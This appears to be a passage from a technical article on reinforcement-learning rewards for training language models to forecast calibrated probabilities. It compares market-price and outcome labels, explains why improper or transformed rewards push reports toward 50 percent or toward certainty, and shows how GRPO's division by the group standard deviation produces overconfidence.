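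Levy suspects that the short summaries limited all the models. One summary wrongly indicated that a market on whether the Israel–Iran ceasefire would break had resolved to yes, and the trained model gave a probability of 100 percent while the market stood at 0.6 percent. With longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the trained models.

According to the later note, eight of 1,024 summaries contained the current price or a figure close to it. Levy calculates that this could change the gap between two models by at most 0.039, well below the observed gap of 0.2 to 0.3. The last 128 questions of the single pass were the validation set, so the test questions were new to the model but not later in time. More fundamentally, the scores measure agreement with prices, so they do not show that the models predicted outcomes better than Claude.

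A price can be a good label even when traders know more than the model. In the earlier example, an article reveals whether a 70 percent event is really a 90 or a 50 percent one. If traders have read it and the model has not, the price will be 0.9 half the time and 0.5 the other half. The label averages 0.7, which is the honest report for the model. Its standard deviation is 0.2, compared with 0.46 for the outcome, so 64 questions labeled with prices give as precise an average as 336 labeled with outcomes.

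The problem arises when the model has information that traders lack. If only the model has the article, the price stays at 0.7, and the reward penalizes the model for correctly reporting 0.9. Training on prices therefore leads a model to ignore any information that traders have missed.

Prices can also be wrong on average, although in busy markets the error may be small. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) examined Polymarket prices just before professional basketball games and found a Brier score of 0.203 and an ECE of 0.027. Recalibrating the prices with a curve fitted to earlier games made both slightly worse, at 0.204 and 0.034. This is good evidence that the error is small for heavily traded games with quick results, but weak evidence for thinly traded questions or those that resolve months later.

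The LessWrong post *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, whose author describes the same Oxford thesis, reports that training on prices from high-volume markets brought fast gains on similar questions but generalized poorly to others. The author suspects that high-volume markets attract so much online commentary that the model learns to find other people's forecasts, which is useless on questions that few people have discussed.

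The author then switched to real outcomes and reports much larger gains with a bigger model, DeepSeek V3.1. These gains suggest that outcome noise need not prevent learning, but they don't show that outcomes are better labels, because the model also gained a new set of research tools. The author compares learning from noisy outcomes to ordinary language-model training, where the next word is sometimes a typo and a falling learning rate averages out these errors.

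The post also advises against very large groups. A large enough group will include one forecast near 0 and another near 100 percent, and whichever matches the outcome gets the highest reward. These extreme forecasts still score worse on average, but each outcome strongly reinforces one of them. The post reports that this was a serious problem for small models and less so for larger ones, whose forecasts were more consistently reasonable.

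### Football win rates and protected reasoning

Past frequencies can also replace the single outcome. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate the chance that the team with the ball would win an American football game in progress. They used the betting market as a benchmark.

They first rewarded each forecast by the final result of the game, which made calibration worse. Every play in a game shares one result, so 150 forecasts from one game have the same problem as 150 forecasts made on different dates for one event. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025) study this problem in conventional statistical models in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*. They simulate a simplified football game whose true win probabilities are known, to test how well a model recovers them from noisy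 and highly correlated plays.

Singh and colleagues replaced each game's result with an empirical win rate, the share of past games won by teams in a comparable situation. If such teams won 140 of 200 games, the label would be 0.70. Its standard error would be about 0.03, compared with a standard deviation of 0.46 for a single result.

The second change protected the model's reasoning. A policy gradient normally applies the same advantage to every token in a response, so a lucky outcome reinforces the whole argument as well as the final probability. Singh and colleagues found that training this way made the reasoning incoherent. To prevent this, they tried direct prediction, in which the model gives a probability without reasoning first, and a gradient mask, which applies the update only to the answer.

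To see what the mask does, split the log probability of a response into two parts:

log π(response) = log π(reasoning) + log π(answer | reasoning).

The mask drops the first part from the update. The model still learns which probability to give after a given argument, but the reward no longer directly changes which arguments it writes. Since both parts share parameters, the reasoning can still shift indirectly.

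With direct prediction and the win-rate reward, the model matched the betting market's calibration and was better calibrated than a frontier model with no special training. But its Brier score was the same as those of the frontier model and a simple table-based estimator. Singh and colleagues attribute the market's small remaining advantage to live game information that the others lacked.

The tie with the table is expected, because the best report under this reward is the win rate. If the prompt mentioned an injured quarterback and the win rate did not account for injuries, training would discourage the model from using that information. The study shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model a set of reliable frequencies, but not that it can improve on them.

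The mask has a similar drawback, because it prevents good rewards from improving the reasoning as well as noisy rewards from damaging it. AlphaBet applied its rewards to all the tokens that the model wrote, including reasoning and searches, and the model got better at searching and at using evidence. Training on single outcomes therefore doesn't always corrupt a model's reasoning. When it does, the corruption may be hard to notice. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a coherent argument does not guarantee that the forecast follows from it.

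### How much bias a quieter label is worth

A label reduces noise but brings its own errors. Suppose it is off by b on average and also varies around that average with a standard deviation of s. Over n comparable questions, learning from labels leaves an average squared error of about b² + s²/n. Learning from outcomes leaves q(1 − q)/n. Outcomes become the better choice once

n > (q(1 − q) − s²)/b².

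For 70 percent events and s = 0.05, the threshold depends heavily on the bias:

| Average bias of the label | Comparable questions at which outcomes become better |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,075 |
| 0.03 | 231 |
| 0.05 | 83 |
| 0.10 | 21 |

A developer with a few hundred questions of one kind and a busy market in them should probably start by training on market prices. With thousands of questions, or only a thin market, outcomes are the safer target. The calculation assumes that the random errors in the labels are independent across questions. Errors in a table of win rates are not independent, because every forecast made in the same situation gets the same wrong number. These errors act as bias, and only more past games or a better estimator can reduce them.

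Defining game situations more narrowly makes the past games in each one more comparable but leaves fewer of them. *Analytics, have some humility* (2023) describes an alternative that estimates how each play changes the state of the game and simulates complete games. This uses every play as evidence, but any error in the model of play carries over into the label.

A developer could also use a weighted average of the outcome and the price as the label. With a quarter of the weight on the outcome and a price with b = 0.03 and s = 0.05, separating reports of 0.7 and 0.8 by their distance from the mean label across questions would take about 23 questions if the target were unbiased. But the blend keeps three-quarters of the price's bias, so the target would be about 0.72 rather than 0.7. Training first on prices to remove large errors and then on outcomes would avoid a permanent bias, but the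 second stage would need enough new questions to correct the bias learned from the prices.

The same noise makes it hard to measure the bias in advance. For events with a 70 percent chance, detecting an average label error of 3 points at two standard errors takes about 930 resolved questions. Detecting an error of 1 point takes about 8,400, which is more than Turtel and colleagues used for training.

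## Telling honest uncertainty from hedging toward 50 percent

A model that often forecasts near 50 percent may be expressing honest uncertainty, either because it has little information about the questions or because its reasoning varies so much between attempts that a cautious forecast is the best it can give. But its reward may also favor forecasts closer to 50 percent than its information justifies. The forecasts can look alike in all three cases, and correcting for the wrong cause makes them worse.

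### The base rate as a yardstick

In Turtel and colleagues' test set, 28.5 percent of the events happened. Always forecasting that base rate gives a Brier score of 0.204, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50 percent. A forecaster who knows only the base rate should therefore state it rather than 50 percent. Brier intended this, writing in a passage that *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities* quotes that his score encourages a forecaster without skill to state the long-run frequency of the weather in question.

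A model stuck at exactly 50 percent has failed to learn even the base rate, which is the easiest thing to learn from the data. By the formula for outcome noise, 16 × 0.204 / 0.215² ≈ 71 questions are enough to distinguish a base rate of 28.5 percent from 50 percent at two standard errors. Noise alone is therefore a poor explanation for why models like Levy's settled on 50 percent, unless about half of the training events happened. Better explanations are a distorted reward or a group of rollouts that all answer 50 percent, because equal rewards produce no update.

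A recorded answer of 50 percent sometimes means that the model submitted no forecast. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a search agent that keeps a running summary of its evidence and current probability. Without that summary, the model Kimi K2.5 submitted a forecast on only 6.2 percent of market questions, and the failed runs counted as 0.5. Murphy therefore left these results out of the comparison.

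### Noisy reasoning

Suppose the true probabilities in a question set average 0.285 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the model's reasoning adds a random error that also has a standard deviation of 0.2. Ignoring the limits at 0 and 1, the best linear correction is

report = base rate + k × (estimate − base rate), with k = 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.5.

A proper reward favors correcting an estimate of 0.685 to a report of 0.485, even though the change looks like hedging, because the correction halves the average squared error from 0.04 to 0.02. It pulls estimates toward the base rate, not necessarily toward 50 percent, so an estimate of 0.5 becomes 0.39.

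*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) discusses a similar account of human judgment, the Bayesian Sampler, in which people draw a few mental samples of an event and combine them with a prior. With ten samples and a prior that treats all probabilities as equally likely, the average judgment of an event with a 90 percent chance is (9 + 1)/12, or about 83 percent. Such caution is honest only if the prior suits the questions, and a prior centered on 50 percent does not suit a set in which 28.5 percent of events happen.

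*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether shrinkage would help a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search. They grouped each question with related ones and pulled its forecast toward the group's mean, by an amount that depended on how much repeated runs disagreed. The Brier score improved by only 0.9 percent, or 1.6 percent when the amount varied by question. This small gain is weak evidence against shrinkage, because each group included the question's negation, which made the group's mean a poor substitute for a base rate.

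### Rewards that favor the wrong number

Suppose a developer replaces the squared error with |p − y|^a. If the true probability is q, the average penalty is q(1 − p)^a + (1 − q)p^a. For a above 1, setting its slope to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = (q/(1 − q))^(1/(a − 1)).

If the penalty is the absolute error raised to the power a, the best report has odds equal to the true odds raised to the power 1/(a − 1). With a = 4, true odds of 9 to 1 become 2.08 to 1, so the best report for a 90 percent event is 67.5 percent. When a is between 1 and 2, the best report is more extreme than the true probability, and at a = 1, which is plain absolute error, it is 0 or 1. Small departures from 2 do little harm, since at a = 2.01 the best report for a 90 percent event is still 89.8 percent.

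The same thing happens when code applies a curve to a proper score. Let f be the curve, with slope f′, and let S₁(p) and S₀(p) be the original scores when the event does and does not happen. A best report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × f′(S₁(p)) / f′(S₀(p)).

If f, the function applied to the score, is a straight line, its slope is the same for both outcomes and cancels, so the honest report is best. If f flattens as the score rises, its slope is smaller at the score for the likelier outcome, which moves the best report toward 50 percent.

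Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that when a rule treats yes and no alike, the best report for a forecaster who dislikes financial risk lies strictly between 50 percent and their true belief, and moves closer to 50 percent as risk aversion grows. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give an example in which the payment is 100 × (1 − squared error). An analyst who believes a project has a 75 percent chance of success and reports 75 percent receives 93.75 if it succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an expected payment of 81.25. Reporting 50 percent guarantees 75, which a sufficiently cautious analyst prefers.

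A policy gradient maximizes the average reward, so it doesn't introduce risk aversion, but reward code that transforms the score with a curve that flattens as the score rises has the same effect. The table gives the best report under several transformations.

| Reward | Best report, 90 percent event | Best report, 28.5 percent event |
|---|---|---|
| Brier reward plus a constant, or times a positive constant | 0.90 | 0.285 |
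| Square root of (1 − squared error) | 0.83 | 0.335 |
| −1 / (probability given to what happened) | 0.75 | 0.387 |
| Minus the square of the Brier penalty (a = 4) | 0.675 | 0.424 |
| Minus the square root of the Brier penalty (a = 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Brier reward, with the penalty capped at 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| tanh of the log score | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows are easy mistakes to make. A cap on the Brier penalty, though it looks harmless, reduces the penalty for the worst misses, so a forecaster scores better on average by claiming certainty than by reporting its honest probability, unless the event is exactly 50 percent likely. Applying tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, has the same effect on the log score.

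A few curves preserve the honest report. The log score is a curved function of the Brier penalty, and it remains proper because its slope against the Brier reward is the same for an error of e as for an error of 1 − e. A curve chosen for convenience will rarely have this property, so a developer who wants a different shape should choose another proper rule. If a training framework applies a known curve that the developer can't remove, Liu and Saona describe a fix from earlier work, which is to apply the inverse curve to a proper score first. For example, if the framework squares every penalty, the developer can supply the absolute error, and squaring it gives the Brier penalty.

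Murphy reports results on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √average Brier score). Transforming the score after averaging is harmless, because the index ranks forecasters exactly as the Brier score does. But if the same formula is used as a reward on each question, it becomes 100 × (1 − |p − y|), where p is the forecast and y is the outcome, and this favors forecasts of 0 or 1.

### Caution left over from earlier training

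A model can also hedge before anyone trains it to forecast. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) argue in *AIA Forecaster* that language models lean toward 50 percent, probably because of training on human feedback, though they did not test that cause. In one of their examples, a model had to forecast whether a swimming record would survive for a month. It calculated that the record had a better than 99 percent chance of surviving any given week, then lowered its forecast from 98 to 97 percent "to hedge" against unknowns. The record survived, but one outcome cannot show that 97 percent was too low, and the model's reasoning included the fair point that swimmers tend to break records at major meets.

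Their statistical evidence is stronger. On ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions from prediction markets and public datasets, they averaged ten forecasts per question and then multiplied the log odds by √3. This correction, a form of Platt scaling, turns 60 percent into 67 and 90 percent into 98. It improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076.

However, the best multiplier for a group of expert human forecasters on the same benchmark was 1.72, close to √3, even though they weren't trained on chatbot feedback. The AI system's best multiplier was 2.27, so it may have been more cautious than the experts, but much of the gain could come from combining forecasts.

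Later results are also evidence against a universal correction. Yuan and colleagues applied the same multiplier to single GPT-5.1 forecasts, and the Brier score got 1.7 percent worse. Murphy found no clear overall gain from Platt scaling for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though preliminary tests showed small gains for Kimi K2.5.

### Why averaging helps

For any set of forecasts of one event,

average of (pᵢ − y)² = (average forecast − y)² + variance of the forecasts.

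The penalty of the average forecast is therefore lower than the average individual penalty by exactly the variance of the forecasts, whatever the outcome. For the earlier group of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the individual penalties average 0.1275 if the event happens, while the average forecast of 0.675 has a penalty of 0.1056. The difference of 0.0219 is the variance.

If repeated forecasts of a question have variance v, averaging m of them lowers the expected Brier score by v(1 − 1/m). Averaging five forecasts gives 80 percent of the possible improvement, and averaging ten gives 90 percent. The improvement can therefore be used to estimate how much a model's forecasts of the same question vary. In Alur and colleagues' results, averaging ten forecasts improved the score from 0.1182 to 0.1140, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.07 between attempts. In Yuan and colleagues' results,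 averaging improved the score from 0.1517 to 0.1417, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.105.

When a model reasons more steadily, its forecasts vary less between attempts, so averaging them helps less. On market questions, Murphy's running summary cut the standard deviation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempts from 0.094 to 0.030, and accuracy improved. At 0.030, averaging would improve the score by less than 0.001. With GPT-5.4, the summary slightly increased the spread and did not clearly improve accuracy overall.

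Training has a similar effect. Taking the median of five forecasts improved the Brier score of Turtel and colleagues' untrained model by 0.0073, about twice as much as it improved their Brier-trained model's score.

### When to move the average

A model that correctly shrinks each forecast for its own noise has shrunk too much once someone averages the forecasts, because the average is less noisy. In the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for both the true probabilities and the errors, the average squared distances from the truth are:

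| Forecast | Average squared distance from the true probability |
|---|---|
| One raw estimate | 0.040 |
| One estimate, shrunk halfway to the base rate | 0.020 |
| Average of five shrunk estimates | 0.012 |
| Average of five raw estimates | 0.008 |
| Either average, after the best linear adjustment | 0.007 |

The right direction to adjust an average of estimates depends on whether the model had already shrunk each estimate toward the base rate. If it had, the average should move away from the base rate, to 1.67 times its original distance. If the estimates were raw, the average should move toward the base rate, to 0.83 times its original distance.

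Another reason to move an average outward is that forecasters may have different information. In the earlier game, where the event is two heads in two tosses, one forecaster might see the first toss and another the second. If both see heads, each honestly says 50 percent, yet the event is certain. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) treats this as the general case, in which a good method collects the information spread across forecasters and a plain average cannot. Repeated answers to a fixed prompt draw on the same information, so this reason applies mainly to different models or to agents that run their own searches.

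It also matters which probability the forecast is pushed away from. In the coin game, the average is 50 percent, so pushing it away from 50 percent would leave it unchanged. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) notes that the adjustment should, more precisely, move the forecast away from the prior probability. Multiplying the log odds by √3 turns an honest base-rate forecast of 28.5 percent into 16.9 percent and worsens its Brier score from 0.204 to 0.217. It is safer to multiply the difference between the forecast's log odds and the base rate's log odds.

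Averaging probabilities near 0 or 1 also pulls the forecast toward the middle, because there is more room for error on that side. Suppose two forecasts of an event with a 95 percent chance miss by 1.5 in log odds, one in each direction. The forecasts are then 98.8 and 80.9 percent. Averaging the probabilities gives 89.9 percent, while averaging the log odds gives 95. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* points out that the median also avoids this pull. In practice the difference is small. Murphy found a slight gain from averaging log odds, and Alur and colleagues got 0.1138 with the median and 0.1140 with the mean.

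None of this justifies pushing averaged forecasts away from 50 percent by a fixed amount. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Jose, 2017) shows that the best combination is not always further from 50 percent than the average. Murphy also used cross-validation to set how far to pull averaged forecasts toward 50 percent, and the best setting was no pull. A developer should fit the adjustment on resolved questions, with the same number of forecasts per question as it will use in practice.

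### Finding the cause

Comparing forecasts both within and across questions separates most of the causes.

| Cause | Sign in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Little information | Forecasts stay near the base rate and match observed frequencies | Better evidence or search |
| Noisy reasoning | Repeated forecasts of the same question disagree | Steadier reasoning or averaging, then a fitted adjustment |
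| Flattening reward | Repeated forecasts agree but lie too close to 50 percent, on both sides | A proper reward and further training |
| Caution from earlier training | The reasoning supports one number and the answer gives a milder one | Training with a proper reward, or a fitted correction |
| Failed runs | A spike at exactly 50 percent, with no forecast in the response | Separate counting and a better answer format |

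Keeping a model close to a reference model during training preserves habits from before training, so the effect on its forecasts can look like leftover caution. Recalibration tests on resolved questions can measure how far the forecasts lean toward 50 percent, but they can't identify the cause.

When reasoning is noisy, a second model that reads the arguments may improve forecasts more than averaging does. Yuan and colleagues trained a model to revise forecasts after reading the reasoning behind related ones, and the Brier score improved by 9.3 percent. Without the reasoning, it improved by 2.7 percent. Averaging ten runs improved it by 6.6 percent, and the difference between 6.6 and 9.3 percent could be due to chance.

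If a developer suspects that a distorted reward caused the hedging and knows the reward's formula, they can sometimes correct the forecasts without retraining. A model that has fully adapted to the fourth-power penalty outputs the cube root of the true odds, so cubing its odds recovers the honest forecast. A real model will have adapted only partly, so the developer needs to fit the exponent.

A more direct test is to give the model strong evidence. If it moves to 99 percent after reading an article that justifies 99 percent, its earlier caution probably came from missing information. A model that has fully adapted to the fourth-power penalty would report only about 82 percent.

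## Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation

The original GRPO divides each centered reward by the standard deviation of its group's rewards. On a math problem with a fixed answer, this changes the size of the update but not which response the update favors. On a forecasting question, the standard deviation also depends on whether the event happened, so dividing by it gives the two outcomes different weights and shifts the reported probability that training favors.

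### The tilted target

In the earlier example, four rollouts reported 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 for a 70 percent event. Their Brier rewards have a standard deviation of 0.088 if the event happens and 0.210 if it does not. Dividing by these numbers multiplies the advantages by about 11 in the first case and about 5 in the second. Averaged over the two outcomes, the advantages are:

| Report | Centered only | Centered and divided |
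|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.0175 | −0.64 |
| 0.6 | +0.0125 | −0.09 |
| 0.7 | +0.0225 | +0.28 |
| 0.9 | −0.0175 | +0.46 |

Centering favors the honest report of 0.7, but the division makes 0.9 the most strongly reinforced report in the group.

For the general case, let μ₁ and σ₁ be the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards if the event happens, and μ₀ and σ₀ the same quantities if it does not. The average standardized advantage of report p is

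q·(S(p, 1) − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − q)·(S(p, 0) − μ₀)/σ₀.

Up to a positive factor, this is the centered expected score of p for an event whose probability is not q but

q̃ = (q/σ₁) / (q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀).

A strictly proper rule therefore favors reports near q̃, which equals q only if the two spreads are equal. In the example, q̃ is 0.847, closer to 0.9 than to 0.7. Bereket and Leskovec derived this weighting for yes-or-no questions. Ye and colleagues proved it for any number of outcomes in the limit of large groups, and call q̃ a tilted target. In small groups, the formula is exact for any given set of reports, but the spreads vary between samples.

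### What remains when the reports agree

As training proceeds, the reports in a group usually draw together. Suppose they lie close to their mean m, with a standard deviation of s. Near m, the score changes with slope (1 − m)w(m) if the event happens and −m·w(m) if it does not, where w is the rule's weight function. The reward spreads are therefore

σ₁ ≈ (1 − m)·w(m)·s and σ₀ ≈ m·w(m)·s.

Dividing by them leaves an advantage of (p − m)/s if the event happens and −(p − m)/s if it does not. The average is

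(2q − 1)·(p − m)/s.

The weight function cancels, so every smooth proper rule with a positive weight at m gives the same update. The sign of 2q − 1 determines which way the reports move, and its magnitude affects only how fast. The sign is positive whenever the event is more than 50 percent likely, so training favors the highest report in the group for a 51 percent event just as it does for a 99 percent event.

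Negative absolute error, −|p − y|, has exactly these standardized advantages. When the group's forecasts nearly agree, standardization therefore makes the Brier reward or the log score act like absolute error, and the best report for an event with a 70 percent probability becomes 1.

The same approximation shows how the target moves. Substituting the two spreads into the formula for q̃ gives

odds of q̃ = odds of q × odds of m.

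When reports center on the honest 0.7, the target is 0.845. As reports move to each new target, the target rises to 0.927, then 0.967, and so on toward 1. If reports start at 0.3, on the wrong side of 50 percent, the target is 0.5, which is still below 0.7 but moves them in the right direction. Standardization pushes reports away from 50 percent, so it does not explain why Levy's models settled there.

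With two rollouts per question, the result is exact. Standardization then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. A report of 0.99 beats a report of 0.7 whenever the event happens, so for a 70 percent event it gets an advantage of +1 in 70 percent of cases and −1 in the rest. Under the Brier reward, the honest report of 0.7 wins less often but by a much larger margin, which the division discards.

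Changing the scoring rule cannot fix this. Ye and colleagues note that multiplying all the rewards for one outcome by a constant leaves the standardized advantages unchanged, apart from the small number added to prevent division by zero. Without standardization, doubling the Brier reward whenever the event does not happen should lower the best report for a 70 percent event from 0.70 to 0.54.

The distortion is weakest when reports are widely scattered. Bereket and Leskovec simulated advantages for an event with a 70 percent probability under three policies, each a beta distribution over reports. The table gives the tilted targets calculated from the formula for continuous versions of those policies.

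| Policy | Average report | Target, Brier reward | Target, log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1), all reports equally likely | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Beta(5.7,3), with its peak at 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Beta(50,1), almost all reports near 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A model whose reports are scattered at the start therefore gets nearly correct incentives at first. The incentives become wrong as the model learns, and if it becomes overconfident, the rewards don't move its reports back toward 0.7.

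### Simulated categories and gene experiments

Bereket and Leskovec tested the prediction in August 2025, using the log score in the simulation and gene experiments described earlier. The table compares standardized GRPO with three methods that do not divide by the group's standard deviation.

| Method | Simulation, ECE | Simulation, AUC-ROC | Genes, ECE | Genes, AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
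| GRPO, centered only | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

In the simulation, standardized GRPO ended up reporting 0.99, the highest value available, for every category with a true rate above 50 percent, and 0.01 for every category below. The true rates were drawn uniformly, so those above 50 percent averaged about 75 percent. Reporting 0.99 for these categories gives a calibration error of about 0.24, which nearly matches the measured 0.239.

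The lower AUC shows that the forecasts became worse at ranking events by probability, as well as less calibrated. If a model reports 0.99 for both a 55 percent event and a 95 percent event, no later adjustment of its forecasts can separate the two. All four methods in the simulation had 75 percent accuracy at a threshold of 50 percent, because accuracy depends only on which side of 50 percent each forecast falls, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

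In the gene experiments, which used real data, Qwen3-4B estimated the chance that suppressing one gene with CRISPR, a gene-targeting technique, would strongly affect a pattern of activity across other genes. Half of the selected cases showed strong effects, and the suppressed genes in the test did not appear in training. Accuracy again barely differed, at 67 to 68 percent.

The gene result probably overstates how much calibration a careful developer would lose. For the other three methods, Bereket and Leskovec chose the version with the best validation reward, which came at step 180. They used the same step for standardized GRPO to see where it would end up, although its validation reward had begun to fall early in training. An earlier version would have been better calibrated but less trained.

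### AlphaBet with and without the division

Ye and colleagues ran the same comparison on world events. They trained GLM-4.5-Air with the Brier reward and with the log score, each with and without dividing by the group's standard deviation, and kept everything else the same. These are the results on Forecast-Dojo after 39 training steps, with Brier scores on the scale from 0 to 2.

| Training reward | Divided by standard deviation? | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score | Unusable forecasts, of 3,188 |
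|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Both standardized models scored worse than the untrained model's 0.731. Unusable answers, which each count as a Brier score of 2, account for much of the difference between the Brier runs with and without the division. Excluding them, the averages are about 0.71 with the division and 0.67 without it. Unusable answers were rare in the log runs, and excluding them hardly changes the gap of 0.09. Standardization did not increase the number of unusable answers in the log run, so the 121 in the Brier run may be specific to that run.

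Ye and colleagues avoided this complication by comparing each pair of models only on questions where both gave a usable forecast. Dividing by the standard deviation still made both scores significantly worse under both rewards, and the gap widened during training. Differences in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.099 and 0.114). Each setting was trained only once, so the tests account for variation among questions but not among training runs.

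In Murphy's decomposition, most of the damage was to reliability, and resolution changed little. The models trained on standardized rewards had become overconfident. This looks like an early stage of the process that ran to completion in the simulation. At this stage, a correction fitted on resolved questions could probably undo much of the damage.

The theory applies only loosely to these runs, because some of the spread in AlphaBet's rewards came from the model reading different material in different rollouts.

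### Questions with several options

With more than two outcomes, the tilted target gives each outcome k a weight of q(k)/σₖ, where σₖ is the spread of the rewards if k happens. Ye and colleagues prove that the target is at least as sharp as the true distribution if more likely outcomes always have equal or smaller spreads. Otherwise the target can be flatter or move probability from one outcome to another.

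Suppose options A, B and C have probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and a group of four forecasts centers on exactly those values. The result depends on what the rollouts disagree about. These are the targets under the Brier reward:

| Main disagreement | Reward spread if A, B or C happens | Target for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| B against C | 0.024, 0.083, 0.091 | 0.75, 0.14, 0.11 |
| A against the other two | 0.070, 0.059, 0.059 | 0.41, 0.32, 0.27 |
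| A against B | 0.073, 0.098, 0.034 | 0.37, 0.19, 0.44 |

In the last row, the four forecasts for A, B and C are (0.51, 0.24, 0.25), (0.39, 0.36, 0.25), (0.46, 0.31, 0.23) and (0.44, 0.29, 0.27). The probabilities for C are nearly equal, so the rewards barely differ if C happens. Dividing by that small spread increases C's weight so much that C becomes the favorite, even though it is the least likely option.

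In AlphaBet's runs, the net effect was to sharpen forecasts too much. This is expected if rollouts mostly agree about the favorite and disagree about the long shots, but it need not happen on every question. A single correction for overconfidence may therefore not remove all the errors of a forecaster trained with standardized rewards.

### Ten thousand market questions

Researchers training forecasting models had dropped the division before anyone derived the tilted target. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 Polymarket questions, with news headlines from before each forecast date. They used the Brier reward, groups of four and a single pass through the questions in chronological order. Their modified GRPO differed from the original only in leaving out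 the division.

With the original GRPO, 39.3 percent of the model's forecasts were below 10 percent or above 90 percent, compared with 7.9 percent with the modified version. Extreme forecasts can be reasonable because many market questions have lopsided odds. But the model also gave probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 when its reasoning left room for doubt. In one case it wrote, "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1."

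Turtel and colleagues' explanation for this is close to the theoretical one. An overconfident forecast usually earns a small gain and occasionally suffers a large loss, and dividing by the standard deviation removes that asymmetry. However, some of the modified version's answers switched between English and Chinese or broke into gibberish. The team later added 100,000 generated questions and penalties for such text, and both kinds of failure became less common.

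They also tried ReMax, but with a trained baseline in place of the usual one, which is the reward of the most likely response. Among the models trained on 10,000 questions, it had the best Brier score, 0.199, and the best ECE, 0.067. Its learning rate was twice that of the GRPO runs, so its lead over them may not come from the baseline. The next table shows results for models trained on the larger set and tested on 1,265 later questions. Unusable answers counted as forecasts of 50 percent.

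| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Simulated trading profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 | positive, below both trained models |
| Modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 | $54 on $428 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 | $52 on $433 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 | $39 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 | not applicable |

The two trained models are practically tied, even though ReMax combined seven forecasts. In the trading simulation, each model bought one share per question, at one cent above the market price, on whichever side its forecast implied was underpriced. Nearly all of ReMax's profit came from questions the market priced between 40 and 60 percent. A forecaster can profit this way while being less accurate than the market overall, because it only needs to be right often enough on questions where its forecast differs from the market price.

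These profits suggest that training without the division can produce useful forecasts. The simulation did not include a model trained with it, so we don't know how such a model would have traded. The study's evidence against the division is the difference in extreme forecasts, which came from a comparison where only the division changed.

### The case for standardization

Dividing by the standard deviation became common because it often helps on mathematics. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains the division as an automatic adjustment of the step size to the curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the model's parameters move. A large step can overshoot where the curvature is high, so a good optimizer takes smaller steps there and larger ones elsewhere.

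Ge and colleagues consider questions with one correct answer and a reward of 1 or 0. If the model succeeds with probability π, the variance of its reward is π(1 − π), and they prove that the curvature is at most a constant times this variance. Questions with low variance therefore have low curvature, and dividing by the standard deviation gives larger steps on them. In a simplified model where training on one question does not affect the others, their convergence bound is better than the one for centering alone if the standard deviation, which can be at most 0.5, averages less than 0.4.

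Dividing by the standard deviation raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's training accuracy on grade-school math by about 3 points on easy questions and 7 on hard ones by step 300. It made no clear difference for a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training set. *SeeUPO* (2026) argues that dividing by a standard deviation that varies between questions breaks the convergence guarantee for methods of this kind. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found little difference between several normalization choices in short runs on mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model.

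The argument does not carry over to forecasting, for two reasons. First, Ge and colleagues assume that the response alone determines the reward, so each question has a single standard deviation, and dividing by it rescales the question's whole gradient. In forecasting, the reward also depends on the outcome, so each question has a separate standard deviation for each outcome. If reports center on 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard deviation of the Brier rewards is about 0.03 if the event happens and 0.07 if it does not, but an adaptive step size should be the same in both cases.

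Second, the spread mostly measures luck. When the reports are honest on average, the expected Brier reward of each report depends on the square of its error. If the errors are also normally distributed, the expected rewards in this group have a standard deviation of only about 0.0035. The spreads of 0.03 and 0.07 are roughly 8 and 20 times as large, so they are a poor measure of the curvature of the expected reward.

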